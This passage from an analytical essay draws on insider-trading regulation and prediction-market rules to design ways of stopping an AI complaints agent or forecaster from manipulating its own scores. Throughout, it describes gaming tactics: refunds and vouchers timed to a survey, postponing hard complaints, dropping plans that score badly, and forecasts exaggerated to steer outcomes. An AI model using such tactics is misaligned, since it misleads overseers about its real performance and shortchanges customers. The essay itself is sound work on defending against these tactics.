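Companies rely largely on insiders to obey a blackout, but an agent without the permission can't give the refund. The poor record of blackouts without approval is therefore less discouraging for agents, to the extent that it reflects insiders who traded anyway. The agent might still ask the warehouse's agent to send the customer a gift, much as an insider barred from trading his own company's shares might buy Incyte instead. A few companies ban trading in any share whose price moves closely with their own. A developer could similarly block every action that past data link to higher ratings, but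 would have to exempt real solutions to customers' problems, since those raise ratings too.

Effects that the agent plants before the survey are harder to deal with. Suppose an undeserved refund raises a customer's rating by 1.2 points at first and the effect halves every week:

remaining effect = 1.2 × (½)^(days since the refund ÷ 7)

A customer who gets a refund the day before the survey opens and answers the next day still gives a score about 1.1 points higher. To reduce the effect to 0.15 points by the time the survey opens, the developer has to stop refunds three weeks earlier. Together with the survey week, the block then covers the entire four-week cycle.

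Companies mostly avoid this problem because their blackouts target inside information, which stops being an advantage once it is published. A customer's gratitude has no similar end point, so blocking actions works better against leaked knowledge than against influence over outcomes. If the agent can look up who will receive the survey, the developer can block access to the list until the answers are in, when it no longer helps the agent. The developer can also freeze the case notes while the supervisor reads them. This takes almost no effort, but it doesn't correct notes the agent slanted earlier.

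Blocking refunds does much more harm. A customer whose kettle arrives broken at the start of survey week has to wait a week for her money, and may give a low rating because of the wait. The survey then measures a worse service than customers normally get.

The developer could block refunds only for customers with a survey waiting, which would affect each of them for a few days. But the agent could learn from the block which customers the shop is surveying. Company blackouts leak information in a similar way. Guay and colleagues looked for quarters in which a company's insiders traded unusually little, as they would during a special blackout. These quarters tended to precede announcements of deals and executive changes, and share returns were about 1 percent higher over the following year. The measure is crude, since it labels about a fifth of all quarters as blackouts, but the results suggest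 that outsiders can learn something when insiders trade less than usual.

Decoy blocks would hide the survey better, but they would delay refunds for more customers. If 100 of 1,000 customers receive the survey and the developer blocks refunds only for them, every block identifies a surveyed customer. If the developer also blocks refunds for 300 others chosen at random, only one in four blocked customers is in the survey. That is still well above the one-in-ten chance the agent would have of guessing correctly without the blocks, and 400 customers have to wait instead of 100.

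Approval is probably a better compromise, as the findings of Jagolinzer and colleagues also suggest. During the survey, a program could approve refunds for faults that the courier or warehouse has recorded, and a person could decide the rest. The customer with the broken kettle would not have to wait for the survey to end. The agent would still have some influence, because it could press the claims of surveyed customers and neglect equally good claims from others, so the developer should let customers apply to the approver directly. It would also be worth checking for a rush of refunds just before the approval period starts, since in Guay and colleagues' study it was the late trades that profited from a loose closing date.

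### Ignoring the results

In the second version, the agent may act as usual, but the developer ignores anything measured during the period when scoring the agent. This suits a time when the agent has more influence than normal and customers need it to keep working. Suppose the shop lets the agent hand out vouchers freely during a two-week Christmas sale. The developer would then leave the ratings from those two weeks out of the average and training.

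Customers still get their vouchers and refunds. The developer loses two weeks of ratings, which may be more useful than most because late parcels and sold-out gifts cause problems that the agent rarely sees at other times. The reward also gives the agent no reason to treat customers well during the sale, so its conduct depends on what it learned in other weeks. People could grade a sample of the Christmas cases by hand to replace some of the missing ratings, provided they judge how the agent handled the complaint rather than how pleased the customer was.

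The agent can move cases instead of ratings. Suppose 75 complaints arrive in the weeks before the sale. Sixty are easy and earn an average rating of 4.5, while 15 are hard and earn 2.5, so the overall average is 4.1. If the agent leaves the hard ones until the sale, its average rises to 4.5, but 15 customers wait for weeks.

Whether training encourages an agent to postpone hard complaints depends on what the training program treats as one attempt. If it rewards each complaint separately, a postponed complaint is left out and doesn't raise the reward for the others. If it rewards the average for the whole month, postponing hard complaints raises the reward, so training makes the agent do it more often.

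Sorting complaints by the day they arrive would remove most of this incentive, because the agent has little control over when customers complain. The developer would leave only complaints that arrive during the sale out of the score, and would count older ones whenever the agent deals with them. The agent should then not be able to use vouchers on the older complaints, because otherwise it could delay its hardest cases until Christmas and use vouchers to get good ratings for them.

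Here too, an agent can plant effects that influence its later scores. A customer who received a generous voucher in December may rate the agent kindly when she complains about something else in January. The developer can ignore her ratings for a few more weeks, but would lose more data.

One advantage of ignoring results is that the developer can do it without the agent noticing. The agent sees when a refund is refused, but not when the developer later deletes ratings. The developer can therefore choose extra unscored days at random, so that the agent can't plan around them. The sale is harder to hide, because the agent knows when it has vouchers to give away.

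If the agent can hand out vouchers all year, every week is a sensitive period. Excluding the affected ratings would then exclude nearly all of them, so the developer would need a score that vouchers can't affect.

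## Requiring plans to be fixed in advance

A company blackout stops an insider from trading, but companies often let a trade go ahead if she arranged it earlier. If she chose the date and the amount before she learned anything important, what she learned later can't have influenced the choice. A developer could use the same idea to let an AI agent keep working while it has a lot of influence over its score. The agent would decide what to do beforehand and then carry it out.

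### How insiders exploited the original rule

When the SEC proposed Rule 10b5-1, it doubted that anyone who knows inside information can disregard it when deciding whether to trade. But it recognized that an insider might decide in March to sell, learn bad news in April and complete the sale in May. The rule protects that sale if she had given a broker written instructions in March, for example to sell 5,000 shares on the first trading day of every month unless the price is below $40. These plans are voluntary, and an insider who trades without one lacks this defence if the SEC accuses her.

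The SEC expected insiders to set up regular programs of sales, but the rule didn't require this, as *Gaming the System* (Larcker, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) points out. An insider could adopt a plan for a single sale and sell the same day.

Outsiders knew little about these plans. Executives had to give the adoption date on a form for selling restricted shares, but they filed 99 percent of these forms on paper, and the SEC destroyed the paper after 90 days. Larcker and colleagues bought data from a company that scans the forms. The data covered 20,595 plans that 10,123 executives used between January 2016 and May 2020 to sell $105.3 billion of shares.

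Half of the plans began trading within 76 days, and 39 percent within 60 days. When the first sale came less than 30 days after adoption, the shares did 2.5 percentage points worse than their industry over the next six months, so on average the executives had avoided a loss. After a wait of 30 to 60 days the difference was 1.5 points, and after longer waits it disappeared.

About half of the plans covered only one sale. Shares did poorly after these sales however long the executive had waited to sell, and they did worst after the shortest waits, trailing their industry by about 4 percent. In 38 percent of plans, the executive began selling before the company's next earnings report, and the shares then fell 2 to 3 percent behind their industry. Some executives seem to have used plans to get around blackouts. Larcker and colleagues caution that they can't tell from returns whether any particular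 executive used inside information.

An earlier study, Jagolinzer's *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade* (2009), found that insiders' planned sales tended to follow good company performance and precede bad performance. Insiders who used plans also did better than colleagues who didn't. McCombs School of Business' *SEC Insider Trading Rule Has Loopholes* describes a study by Fich, Parrino and Tran that was more favourable to the rule. Chief executives in that study made smaller abnormal profits on planned sales than on unplanned ones, but when they sold a large part of their holding, planned sales were just as profitable. The plans may therefore have restrained executives mainly when little was at stake.

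An insider could also hold several plans at once, such as one to sell in June and another to sell in September. If she learns in May that the company will announce good news in July, she can cancel the June sale and keep the September one.

A drug-company executive could also profit without changing her trading plan, by choosing when to release news. If she has fixed a sale for June 1, she can announce a failed trial on June 3 instead of May 28. She profits from controlling the date of the announcement, even if she knew nothing about the trial when she adopted the plan.

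### The Peizer case

Terren Peizer founded the healthcare company Ontrak and was its chief executive. The authorities said he sold more than $20 million of Ontrak shares between May and August 2021 while he knew undisclosed bad news about its largest customer (Singh, 2026, *SEC drops insider trading suit against ex-healthcare executive pardoned by Trump*). He sold under preset trading plans, and sales under one plan began three days after he adopted it. In 2023 the Justice Department brought the first criminal case over such a plan, and the SEC also sued him.

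A jury convicted Peizer of securities fraud and insider trading in 2024. Newsday reports that he avoided losses of more than $12.5 million and was sentenced to 42 months in prison and fined $5.25 million. When the trial court in *United States v. Peizer* calculated his gain, it refused to exclude price changes unrelated to the undisclosed news, reasoning that he could not lawfully have adopted the plan at all while he had that information. A developer could treat an invalid plan the same way, by removing all the reward earned under it, not only the part that came from forbidden knowledge.

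The Daily Journal's *Ontrak CEO cites flawed jury instructions, seeks reversal* (2025) reports that Peizer appealed, arguing that the jury had lacked key instructions about intent. President Trump pardoned him on January 16, 2026. The pardon was full and unconditional except for any fines or restitution he had already paid, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Terren S. Peizer*. On August 7 the SEC announced that it and Peizer had jointly asked the court to dismiss its case with prejudice, which would bar it from suing him again on those claims. It added that the decision doesn't necessarily reflect its position in any other case.

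In *Rule 10b5-1 Plans*, Dunshee (2026) thinks the same facts are unlikely to recur because the SEC now requires executives to wait before their first planned trade.

### The 2022 amendments

The SEC adopted the new terms in December 2022, and the main ones took effect on February 27, 2023. The most important is the cooling-off period. A director or officer can't start trading under a plan until the later of

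- 90 days after adopting it
- two business days after the company files its financial report for the quarter in which she adopted it

The wait can't exceed 120 days. If she adopts a plan on January 20, the 90 days end on April 20. But if the company files its report for January to March on Monday, April 26, she has to wait until Wednesday, April 28, the second business day after the filing. If she adopts the plan on March 10 instead, she has to wait until June 8, because the 90 days end then, well after the report.

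The filing date matters because the report discloses much of what she could have known about that quarter. The ceiling weakens this protection for plans adopted early in the last quarter of the year. If she adopts a plan on October 1, she can trade from January 29, before many companies file their annual reports.

Other insiders, such as large shareholders, wait 30 days. Companies that trade in their own shares don't have to wait, because the SEC dropped its proposal to include them. The remaining terms deal with the other weaknesses:

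| Weakness | What the SEC now requires |
|---|---|
| Changing a plan shortly before a trade | A change to the plan starts a new cooling-off period |
| Several plans at once | No overlapping plans, with an exception for sales that cover the tax on share awards |
| Plans for a single sale | No more than one in 12 months |
| Adopting a plan with inside information | Directors and officers certify in writing that they have none and are acting in good faith |
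| Timing news to suit the plan, or cancelling because of inside information | The insider must act in good faith for as long as the plan lasts |
| Secrecy | Companies disclose adoptions, changes and cancellations in their next quarterly or annual report, and insiders mark planned trades on their trade reports |

The waiting period and the limits on the number of plans apply automatically. The SEC relied on good faith to govern the timing of news and the cancellation of plans, so anyone enforcing the rule has to investigate intent again.

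In *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on Final Amendments to Rule 10b5-1*, SEC Commissioner Peirce supported the changes but thought them too strict. She would have preferred a shorter wait for directors and officers, and noted that many commenters had suggested 30 or 60 days. Larcker and colleagues found that executives stopped avoiding losses after about 60 days, which gives her some support, but they recommended a wait of four to six months. Peirce also objected that the rule has no exemption for financial hardship. An insider who suddenly needs money may hesitate to sell for fear of an investigation, even if she has no inside information.

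### Whether insiders gained less

*Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment* (Kim, Kim and Rajgopal, 2025) studied 174,634 sales by directors and officers from 2021 to 2024, about half of them under plans. Among the planned sales with a known adoption date, the proportion made within 90 days of adoption fell from 31.1 to 1.7 percent. The drop may have been larger, because before the reform insiders could choose whether to disclose the date. Larcker and colleagues, who used compulsory forms, put the earlier figure at 58 percent.

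Kim and colleagues then measured each share's return after the sale, minus the return on an index that gives every company equal weight. Over 180 days, this difference was 6.3 percentage points higher for planned sales after the reform, which means that insiders were no longer selling ahead of such large falls. It also rose for unplanned sales, but by 3.9 points less. Compared with unplanned sales, planned sales became 5.4 points less likely to precede disappointing earnings.

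Divakaruni, Hvide and Tveiten (2025), in *Regulatory Reform and Opportunistic Insider Trading*, linked 158,000 sales by executives to the dates when the executives adopted their plans. They too found that executives had earned substantial abnormal returns on single-sale plans and on sales soon after adoption, and that the reform ended such trades. But executives' abnormal returns did not decline. The researchers suggest that some executives had already policed themselves before the reform, and that after it others shifted their opportunistic trades to just within the rule's limits.

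Kim and colleagues' data are consistent with the second explanation. Most of the sales that insiders used to make within 90 days of adopting a plan moved to between 90 and 120 days after adoption. An insider whose information stays secret for four months can wait out the cooling-off period, as skilled traders wait out the six months in Section 16(b).

The choice of years could also explain part of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues compared nine quarters before the reform with seven after it. Share prices fell sharply in 2022 and rose strongly after the reform. Leaving out the 2022 slump did not weaken their results on returns. But when they extended the earlier period back to 2006, the 3.9-point advantage over unplanned sales shrank to 0.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. The advantage on earnings disappointments also nearly vanished.

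The comparison with unplanned sales could also mislead if insiders moved their best-informed sales out of plans. Planned sales would then look more innocent and unplanned sales less so, even if insiders' total gains stayed the same. Kim and colleagues checked this by following insiders who had sold within 90 days of adopting a plan before the reform. These insiders made fewer planned sales afterwards and about as many unplanned ones, so they didn't simply switch. But their unplanned sales became more suspicious relative to other insiders', with 30-day returns 2.3 points lower.

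The figures from Larcker and colleagues allow a rough check on how much the cooling-off period could have achieved by itself. In their data, 14 percent of plans began within 30 days and avoided a loss of 2.5 points, and another 25 percent began between 30 and 60 days and avoided 1.5 points. Eliminating the advantage on all these sales would raise the average return after a sale by

0.14 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 1.5 ≈ 0.7 percentage points

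The two studies cover different years and kinds of shares, but the gap between 0.7 and 3.9 is large. Something besides the cooling-off period probably contributed to the improvement that Kim and colleagues measured. The improvement was at least as large among insiders who had never sold within 90 days of adopting a plan, even though the cooling-off period hardly restricted these insiders.

Honigsberg and Jackson propose that companies' own compliance programs caused part of the improvement. In 2020, the SEC's chairman urged companies to consider waiting periods. The law firm Morrison & Foerster advised clients in November 2022 to adopt them before the SEC required it, and other firms recommended stricter approval of plans. Kim and colleagues found the clearest improvement at companies whose insiders had often sold soon after adopting plans. They take this as a sign that the rule worked where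 it was most needed, but Honigsberg and Jackson note that these companies also had the most room to tighten their own procedures. Fear of prosecution may also have helped, since the government announced the Peizer charges within days of the rule taking effect.

The cooling-off period clearly changed when insiders sell. It is less clear how much it reduced what they gain.

The reform may also have made share prices slightly less accurate. If a price adjusts to news at once, its movements over 15 seconds should have three times the variance of its movements over 5 seconds. Kim and colleagues measured how far each company's shares departed from this:

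departure = | variance over 15 seconds ÷ (3 × variance over 5 seconds) − 1 |

At companies whose insiders had often sold soon after adopting plans, the departure rose by 0.010 relative to other companies. Kim and colleagues think prices there reflected less of what insiders knew, and they describe this loss of information as modest.

### Why cancellation is the hard case

SEC guidance lets an insider cancel a trading plan even when she has inside information, because ordinary insider-trading law forbids certain purchases and sales, and canceling a planned sale is neither.

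Larcker and colleagues give the example of a drug-company executive who plans a sale for just before the results of a trial. Suppose the shares cost $50, and will go to $70 if the trial succeeds and $30 if it fails, with equal probability. She adopts the plan months earlier, when nobody knows the result. If she later learns the drug has failed, she lets the sale go ahead at $50. If she learns it works, she cancels and sells at $70 after the announcement. She gets $60 a share on average, whereas someone who couldn't cancel would get $50. On 10,000 shares, the right to cancel is worth $100,000.

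A cooling-off period doesn't prevent this, because she really had no inside information when she adopted the plan.

Kim and colleagues found 311 voluntary cancellations of sales plans between June 2023 and June 2025. They left out plans that had expired, plans that insiders replaced, and those of people who had left the company. The shares beat the market by an average of 4.5 percent over the 60 days after a cancellation and 10.7 percent over 180 days. Insiders therefore seem to have cancelled sales when they expected the price to rise.

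Some executives may have had honourable reasons for cancelling their planned sales. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, told the SEC that executives sometimes cancel a sale at a very favourable price because they don't want to appear to profit from good news. This could explain why share prices rose before the cancellations, but not why they kept rising afterwards. We also can't tell whether the reform made such cancellations rarer, because companies didn't have to disclose them before it.

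Companies disclosed the cancellations 82 days later on average. Kim and colleagues suggest that faster disclosure might deter more of them, and they found encouraging results for gifts of shares. Some insiders used to backdate gifts to charity to a day when the share price was high, which gave them a bigger tax deduction. The reform cut the average reporting delay from 55 days to 5, and large gifts were no longer followed by the fall in share price that had suggested backdating. But a two-day reporting deadline leaves insiders little time to backdate a gift, whereas having to report a cancellation promptly doesn't prevent them from cancelling. Some commenters also warned the SEC that an immediate report could reveal a coming merger.

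Making it unprofitable to cancel a plan is better than banning cancellation. A ban would be simple, but it would hold people to their plans even when their circumstances had changed for reasons unrelated to the company. A developer can make cancellation unprofitable more easily than the SEC can.

### A preset plan for an AI agent

The complaints agent's plan would mainly cover refunds and vouchers. Before each four-week survey cycle, the agent might commit to giving a full refund when the courier or warehouse has recorded a fault, a $10 voucher when a parcel is more than five days late, and a replacement in other cases. A program would compare each payment with the plan. The agent would still investigate complaints and write to customers as it saw fit.

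An insider certifies that she has no inside information when she adopts a trading plan, but a developer can ensure that an agent has none when it writes its plan. The developer can have a fresh copy of the agent write the plan without access to current survey results. The developer can also wait to draw the survey recipients until the agent has filed the plan, so that no list of recipients exists while the agent is writing it.

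The waiting period should combine a fixed number of days with an event, as the SEC's does. The plan might take effect on the later of

- 14 days after the agent files it
- the day after the current survey closes

If the agent files the plan on day 10 of a 28-day cycle, the 14 days end on day 24, but the plan has to wait until day 29. Without the second condition, an agent that had seen early results could use them while the same survey was still running. Some knowledge will still be useful after any reasonable wait. If the agent knows that a courier strike will continue for two months, it can write the plan around the strike. This is harmless if the agent prepares better service, but less so if it plans to win over the angriest customers with vouchers.

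The agent should have only one plan at a time. Suppose three refund plans are equally good, but each one's average rating varies by chance around 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the agent can try all three and keep only the best result, its expected score is

4.0 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 4.17

where 0.85 is the expected value of the highest of three independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Customers would be no better off, but training would reward the agent for the extra 0.17.

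Abandoning a plan can raise the score in the same way. Suppose each plan is equally likely to earn 3.6 or 4.4, and the agent can tell which after a week. If the developer leaves abandoned plans out of the score, the agent will drop the bad ones and average 4.4 instead of 4.0.

To prevent this, the developer can let the agent change course but keep a random fifth of customers on the original plan. Until the new plan has completed its own waiting period, the agent's score comes only from those customers. Abandoning a bad plan then leaves the low score unchanged, and most customers get the better treatment at once. If the new plan is better, the agent earns a higher score after the wait. A separate copy of the agent should look after the customers on the old plan, because otherwise the agent could give them special attention.

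Some customers would get worse service for a few weeks, which is hard to defend if the plan is causing real harm. A person should be able to end the plan for everyone. The developer would then either use the ratings collected so far or leave out the whole cycle. This is the kind of hardship exemption that Peirce found missing from the SEC's rule. The exemption should depend on evidence from customers or the warehouse, so that the agent can't get it just by describing an emergency.

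The developer should record every change when it happens, with the agent's reasons and what it knew at the time. Kim and colleagues could only watch the share price after a cancellation, but the developer can see how an abandoned plan would have scored, because some customers stay on it. If the agent mostly abandons plans that were heading for low ratings, it may be protecting its score or correcting mistakes. Comparing the old plan's results with the new plan's will help show which.

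### What commitment costs

A preset plan prevents the agent from using what it learns later, including things that would help it do the job. The cost is the difference between choosing after the facts are known and choosing before:

cost = E[maxₐ r(a, s)] − maxₐ E[r(a, s)]

Here *r*(*a*, *s*) is the value of action *a* in situation *s*, and E is the average over the situations that might arise. Suppose half the customers with late parcels want their money back and half still want the goods. The right remedy gets a rating of 4.5 and the wrong one 3.5. An agent that can ask each customer which they want averages 4.5. One that has committed to refunds for everyone averages 4.0, so the commitment lowers its average rating by 0.5.

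A plan that tells the agent to ask customers what they want avoids this loss. Insiders' plans can also contain conditions, such as a minimum price. The main drawback of fixing a plan in advance comes from situations that the agent did not foresee, such as the manufacturer recalling a kettle halfway through the cycle. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's comparison with contracts suggests that no plan will cover everything.

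A looser plan is more flexible but gives less protection. For example, "Give each customer a suitable remedy" fits any case but doesn't commit the agent to a particular remedy. A useful test is whether a program could work out the payment from the plan and the recorded facts, without asking the agent what it meant.

Preset plans therefore suit repetitive decisions better than open-ended work. A programming agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last, so a fixed list of steps would make it nearly useless. It could still commit in advance to a few decisions that affect how its work is measured. For example, before seeing any scores on the public test, an agent that builds a prediction program could set a rule for choosing which version to submit, while remaining free to change the code.

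### Influence inside the plan

Requiring an agent to commit to a plan in advance does not help when it already knows how to move its score. The complaints agent could file a plan to send every customer a $20 voucher the day before the survey. It would need no secret information, and it would follow the plan faithfully. In Shearer and colleagues' benchmark simulation, the manipulator also followed a strategy fixed before the market opened, so a rule requiring preset plans would not have stopped it.

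Training makes this problem worse. A fresh copy of the agent may know nothing about the current survey, but if plans with well-timed vouchers scored highly in past cycles, it will tend to write more such plans. The waiting period keeps this month's information from the agent but doesn't remove what it learned in previous months.

The developer can remove the advantage of good timing by choosing the survey date at random after the agent has filed its plan. The agent could then benefit only by giving vouchers all the time. That would show up in the shop's costs, and a spending limit could prevent it.

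A written plan also lets a reviewer check whether the agent would be influencing its own ratings before any customers are affected. Reading one refund plan a month takes far less time than reviewing thousands of payments, and it's easier to ask why vouchers go out on the 21st before the agent has sent any. The reviewer may still miss a clause that looks like ordinary generosity, so the plan should include an estimate of what each clause will cost and which customers will benefit. A developer could go further and reward the agent for the reviewer's approval instead of for its ratings.

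The agent can also influence the events its plan refers to. If the plan promises a refund whenever the warehouse records a fault, the agent can press the warehouse to record more faults, much as an executive with a fixed sale date can delay bad news until after the sale. The SEC relied on the good-faith requirement to address this. A developer can instead have the warehouse record faults before the agent contacts it, and log any later changes to those records.

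## Not paying an agent on outcomes it can influence

A preset plan doesn't stop an agent from profiting from influence it wrote into the plan. A stricter approach is to ensure that the agent can't change its reward by changing the outcome. The developer then has no gain to take back and no sensitive period to guard. Prediction markets apply a version of this to people, and researchers have developed other versions for AI systems that make forecasts and for agents that act.

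### Bans in prediction markets

A contract on a prediction market typically pays a fixed amount, such as $1, if a stated event happens, and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who can make the event happen can buy the contract for 30 cents, cause the event, and collect the dollar. Kalshi, a US exchange for such contracts, therefore bars people from trading on outcomes they can influence, directly or indirectly. Unlike Section 16(b), this rule keeps the trader from acquiring a stake at all.

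*CFTC Plants the Flag on Regulating Prediction Markets* (Mikuta, 2026) reports that one of the first people Kalshi punished was a candidate for governor of California who had traded about $200 on his own candidacy. He promoted the trades on social media and admitted to Kalshi's investigators that they broke the rules, according to National Law Review's *Know the Outcome?* (2026). Kalshi made him give up $246.36, fined him $2,000 and suspended him for five years. It also caught a YouTube channel's editor who had bet on the contents of the channel's unreleased videos. He gave up $5,397.58 in profits, paid a $15,000 penalty and was suspended for two years. Kalshi announced both cases on February 25, 2026. Until then, no exchange of this kind had disciplined anyone for alleged manipulation of an event contract, according to JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance*.

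By the earlier deterrence calculation, a fine removes the incentive if the chance of being caught is at least the profit divided by the total payment. That threshold is about 11 percent for the candidate and 26 percent for the editor, before counting the suspensions. The candidate advertised his trades, so his case is weak evidence of how often Kalshi would catch a more discreet trader.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates these markets, published an advisory about both cases on the same day. Its enforcement staff warned that such conduct would probably break federal law, and described the candidate's trades as possible fraud or manipulation and the editor's as possible misuse of confidential information he had a duty to protect. But the law is narrower than Kalshi's ban. The CFTC has traditionally let traders use inside information they obtained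 lawfully, and its main anti-fraud rule covers only intentional or reckless deception. Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*, distinguish the informational risk that a trader misuses a secret from the structural risk that a trader can affect the event.

Enforcement has continued. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, describes three Kalshi cases against candidates who bet on their own campaigns. It also describes the CFTC's first insider-trading complaint over event contracts, against a soldier who allegedly used classified intelligence to trade on Polymarket, another prediction market. A ban on certain people works only if the exchange knows who is trading. From January 29, 2027, a new CFTC rule will make exchanges collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*), but that data won't reveal a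 candidate who bets through a relative.

An exchange can also refuse to offer the contract to anyone. Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) reports that the CFTC approved a rule on contracts involving certain specified activities on December 4, 2026. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026). Unlike Kalshi's ban, which restricts who may trade, the rule governs which contracts exchanges may list. The June proposal behind it, the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), covers contracts on terrorism, assassination, war, gaming and unlawful acts. It would have the agency consider, among other things, how useful a contract's price is as information and whether the contract threatens the integrity of the market.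 An assassination contract is the extreme case of paying on an outcome people can influence, because it pays its holder if someone commits the murder. Refusing to list it removes that reward for everyone, including people no exchange could have identified in advance.

Kalshi can bar a candidate from trading because thousands of other people can trade in his place. A developer who wants forecasts from an AI system has a harder problem, because any forecaster gains some influence over the outcome once people act on its predictions.

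### Why an accurate forecast can score worst

Suppose an AI system publishes the probability *p* that a bank will suffer a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. The developer scores it by squared error, so it loses (1 − *p*)² if the run happens and *p*² if it doesn't. If the true probability is *q*, whatever the forecast, then

expected loss = (p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The forecaster can change only the first term, and minimizes it by forecasting *p* = *q*. Squared error is therefore a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives honest forecasts the best expected score, provided the forecaster can't affect the event.

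Now suppose depositors read the forecast and react, so that

q = 0.5 + 0.8 × (p − 0.5)

A forecast of 0.5 is accurate, because it leaves the probability at 0.5, and its expected loss is 0.25. A forecast of 1 makes the run 90 percent likely. The forecaster then loses 1 in the remaining 10 percent of cases, so its expected loss is only 0.10. Substituting the reaction into the expected loss gives

expected loss = 0.25 − 0.6 × (p − 0.5)²

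The expected loss is largest at *p* = 0.5, so the only accurate forecast also gets the worst expected score. A forecast of 0 also has an expected loss of 0.10, so the score rewards causing the run and preventing it equally. The forecaster gains by making the event more predictable.

If the multiplier is α instead of 0.8, the expected loss is 0.25 + (1 − 2α)(*p* − 0.5)². The accurate forecast is then best as long as α is below 0.5, but this holds only for an event that starts out evenly balanced. Suppose the accurate forecast is 0.8 and the multiplier is only 0.2, so that *q* = 0.8 + 0.2 × (*p* − 0.8). Even with this weak influence, the forecaster does best by exaggerating its forecast to 0.9, which raises the probability of the run to 0.82 and lowers its expected loss from 0.16 to 0.154.

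Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that if a forecast's influence varies smoothly and without a special pattern, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, apart from forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. They also simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences.

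A developer should also want more than accuracy. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, readers' reactions make forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent all accurate once published. The forecaster's expected losses under squared error are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, respectively. The forecaster therefore has a reason to avoid 60 percent, but no reason to prefer the forecast that saves the bank.

### Remedies for forecasters

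**A different scoring formula.** For yes-or-no events, a developer can choose a proper scoring rule that leaves little room for exaggeration. Let *G*(*p*) be the score an honest forecaster expects when the event has probability *p*, let *g* be the slope of that curve, and let *g′* be the rate at which the slope changes. The forecaster's gain from making the event slightly more likely is proportional to *g*, and its loss from misreporting is proportional to *g′*. If the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, then

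forecast − true probability = α × g(p) ÷ g′(p)

Under squared error, *g* ÷ *g′* equals *p* − 0.5, so the exaggeration grows as *p* moves away from 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential slope, e^(*Kp*), which makes the ratio 1 ÷ *K* for every *p*. In the first bank example, with α = 0.8, setting *K* to 80 limits the error to one percentage point. The forecaster announces 55 percent and the run becomes 54 percent likely. A larger *K* would bring both numbers closer to 50 percent.

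However, this score penalizes errors very unevenly. With *K* = 80, it penalizes a small error roughly 600,000 times as heavily when the true probability is two-thirds as when it is one-half. A model trained on this score would have almost no reason to be accurate near one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule with such a guarantee has a similar defect, which worsens exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The developer must also know an upper limit on the forecast's influence. With three or more outcomes the method fails, because no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every world within a given limit.

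A developer can also train the forecaster as if its forecasts didn't affect the event's probability. If the system forecasts 90 percent in the first bank example, the run becomes 82 percent likely, so training moves the forecast towards 82. That forecast makes the run 75.6 percent likely, and each further round shrinks the distance from 50 percent by a fifth. The forecaster ends up accurate without ever comparing forecasts by what they would cause.

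Much ordinary training already avoids rewarding a model for outcomes it can influence, but influence can still be rewarded in other ways. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) points out that a model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Developers might also keep whichever of several models scored highest in use, which could be the one whose forecasts most affected events.

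**Audits.** *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an expected penalty that grows with the distance between the forecast and the probability the event would have had without the forecast. In the first bank example, a penalty of *k* × (*p* − 0.5)² makes the accurate forecast best once *k* exceeds 0.6. In the second, where the accurate forecast is 80 percent, no finite penalty removes the exaggeration completely, but setting *k* to 5 reduces it from 10 percentage points to about 1.

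Chan's solution is to pay the forecaster a flat amount and audit some of its forecasts, so that only the audits depend on what it says. The forecaster then does best by being honest, however much its forecasts influence the outcome. Chan doubts that this carries over to algorithms because it isn't clear how an audit would penalize one, but in training a developer can simply subtract reward. It is harder to find an auditor who can tell how far a forecast was from the truth. An auditor who could do that easily would not need the forecaster, so audits make most sense when a team can research a few questions thoroughly and use the AI system for the rest.

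**Forecasts for each possible action.** Many forecasts affect events only because someone reads them and then makes a decision. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of officials who impose social distancing if a forecaster puts the chance of many Covid-19 cases above one-half. In this simplified example, there are always few cases with distancing and many without it. No single forecast can be right, because a high one leads officials to impose distancing and a low one doesn't. But the forecaster can be right by giving a separate forecast for each action, predicting few cases with distancing and many without it.

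This requires the forecast to affect the outcome only through the decision. If frightened readers stay at home whatever officials do, the problem returns. Even when an accurate answer exists, the forecaster may have no reason to give it. Suppose a shop will choose whichever of two returns policies looks more likely to reduce complaints. Policy A has a 50 percent chance and policy B has a 25 percent chance. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the shop chooses A and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If it claims that A has only a 20 percent chance and reports B honestly, the shop chooses B, so the false forecast for A is never tested and the expected squared error falls to 0.1875.

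Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail in this way and propose two repairs. The first scores a forecast by an unbiased estimate of its distance from the actual distribution of outcomes. The second rewards the forecaster for how well the decision turns out and adds a suitably scaled score for accuracy. This second repair tries to give the forecaster the decision-maker's interest rather than separate the forecaster from the outcome, so the shop would have to write down exactly what it wants.

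**Competing forecasters.** Hudson keeps the forecasts for each action but scores two forecasters against each other:

score of forecaster 1 = accuracy of forecaster 1 − accuracy of forecaster 2

The two forecasters' scores always add up to zero. If both are honest, each expects a score of zero whether the shop picks A or B, so neither gains by steering the choice towards the more predictable policy. The shop believes the more favourable forecast for each policy. If forecaster 1 says that A has a 20 percent chance and forecaster 2 correctly says 50 percent, the shop still chooses A, and forecaster 1's squared error is on average 0.09 higher than forecaster 2's. If both say 20 percent, either can gain 0.09 on average by switching to the true figure.

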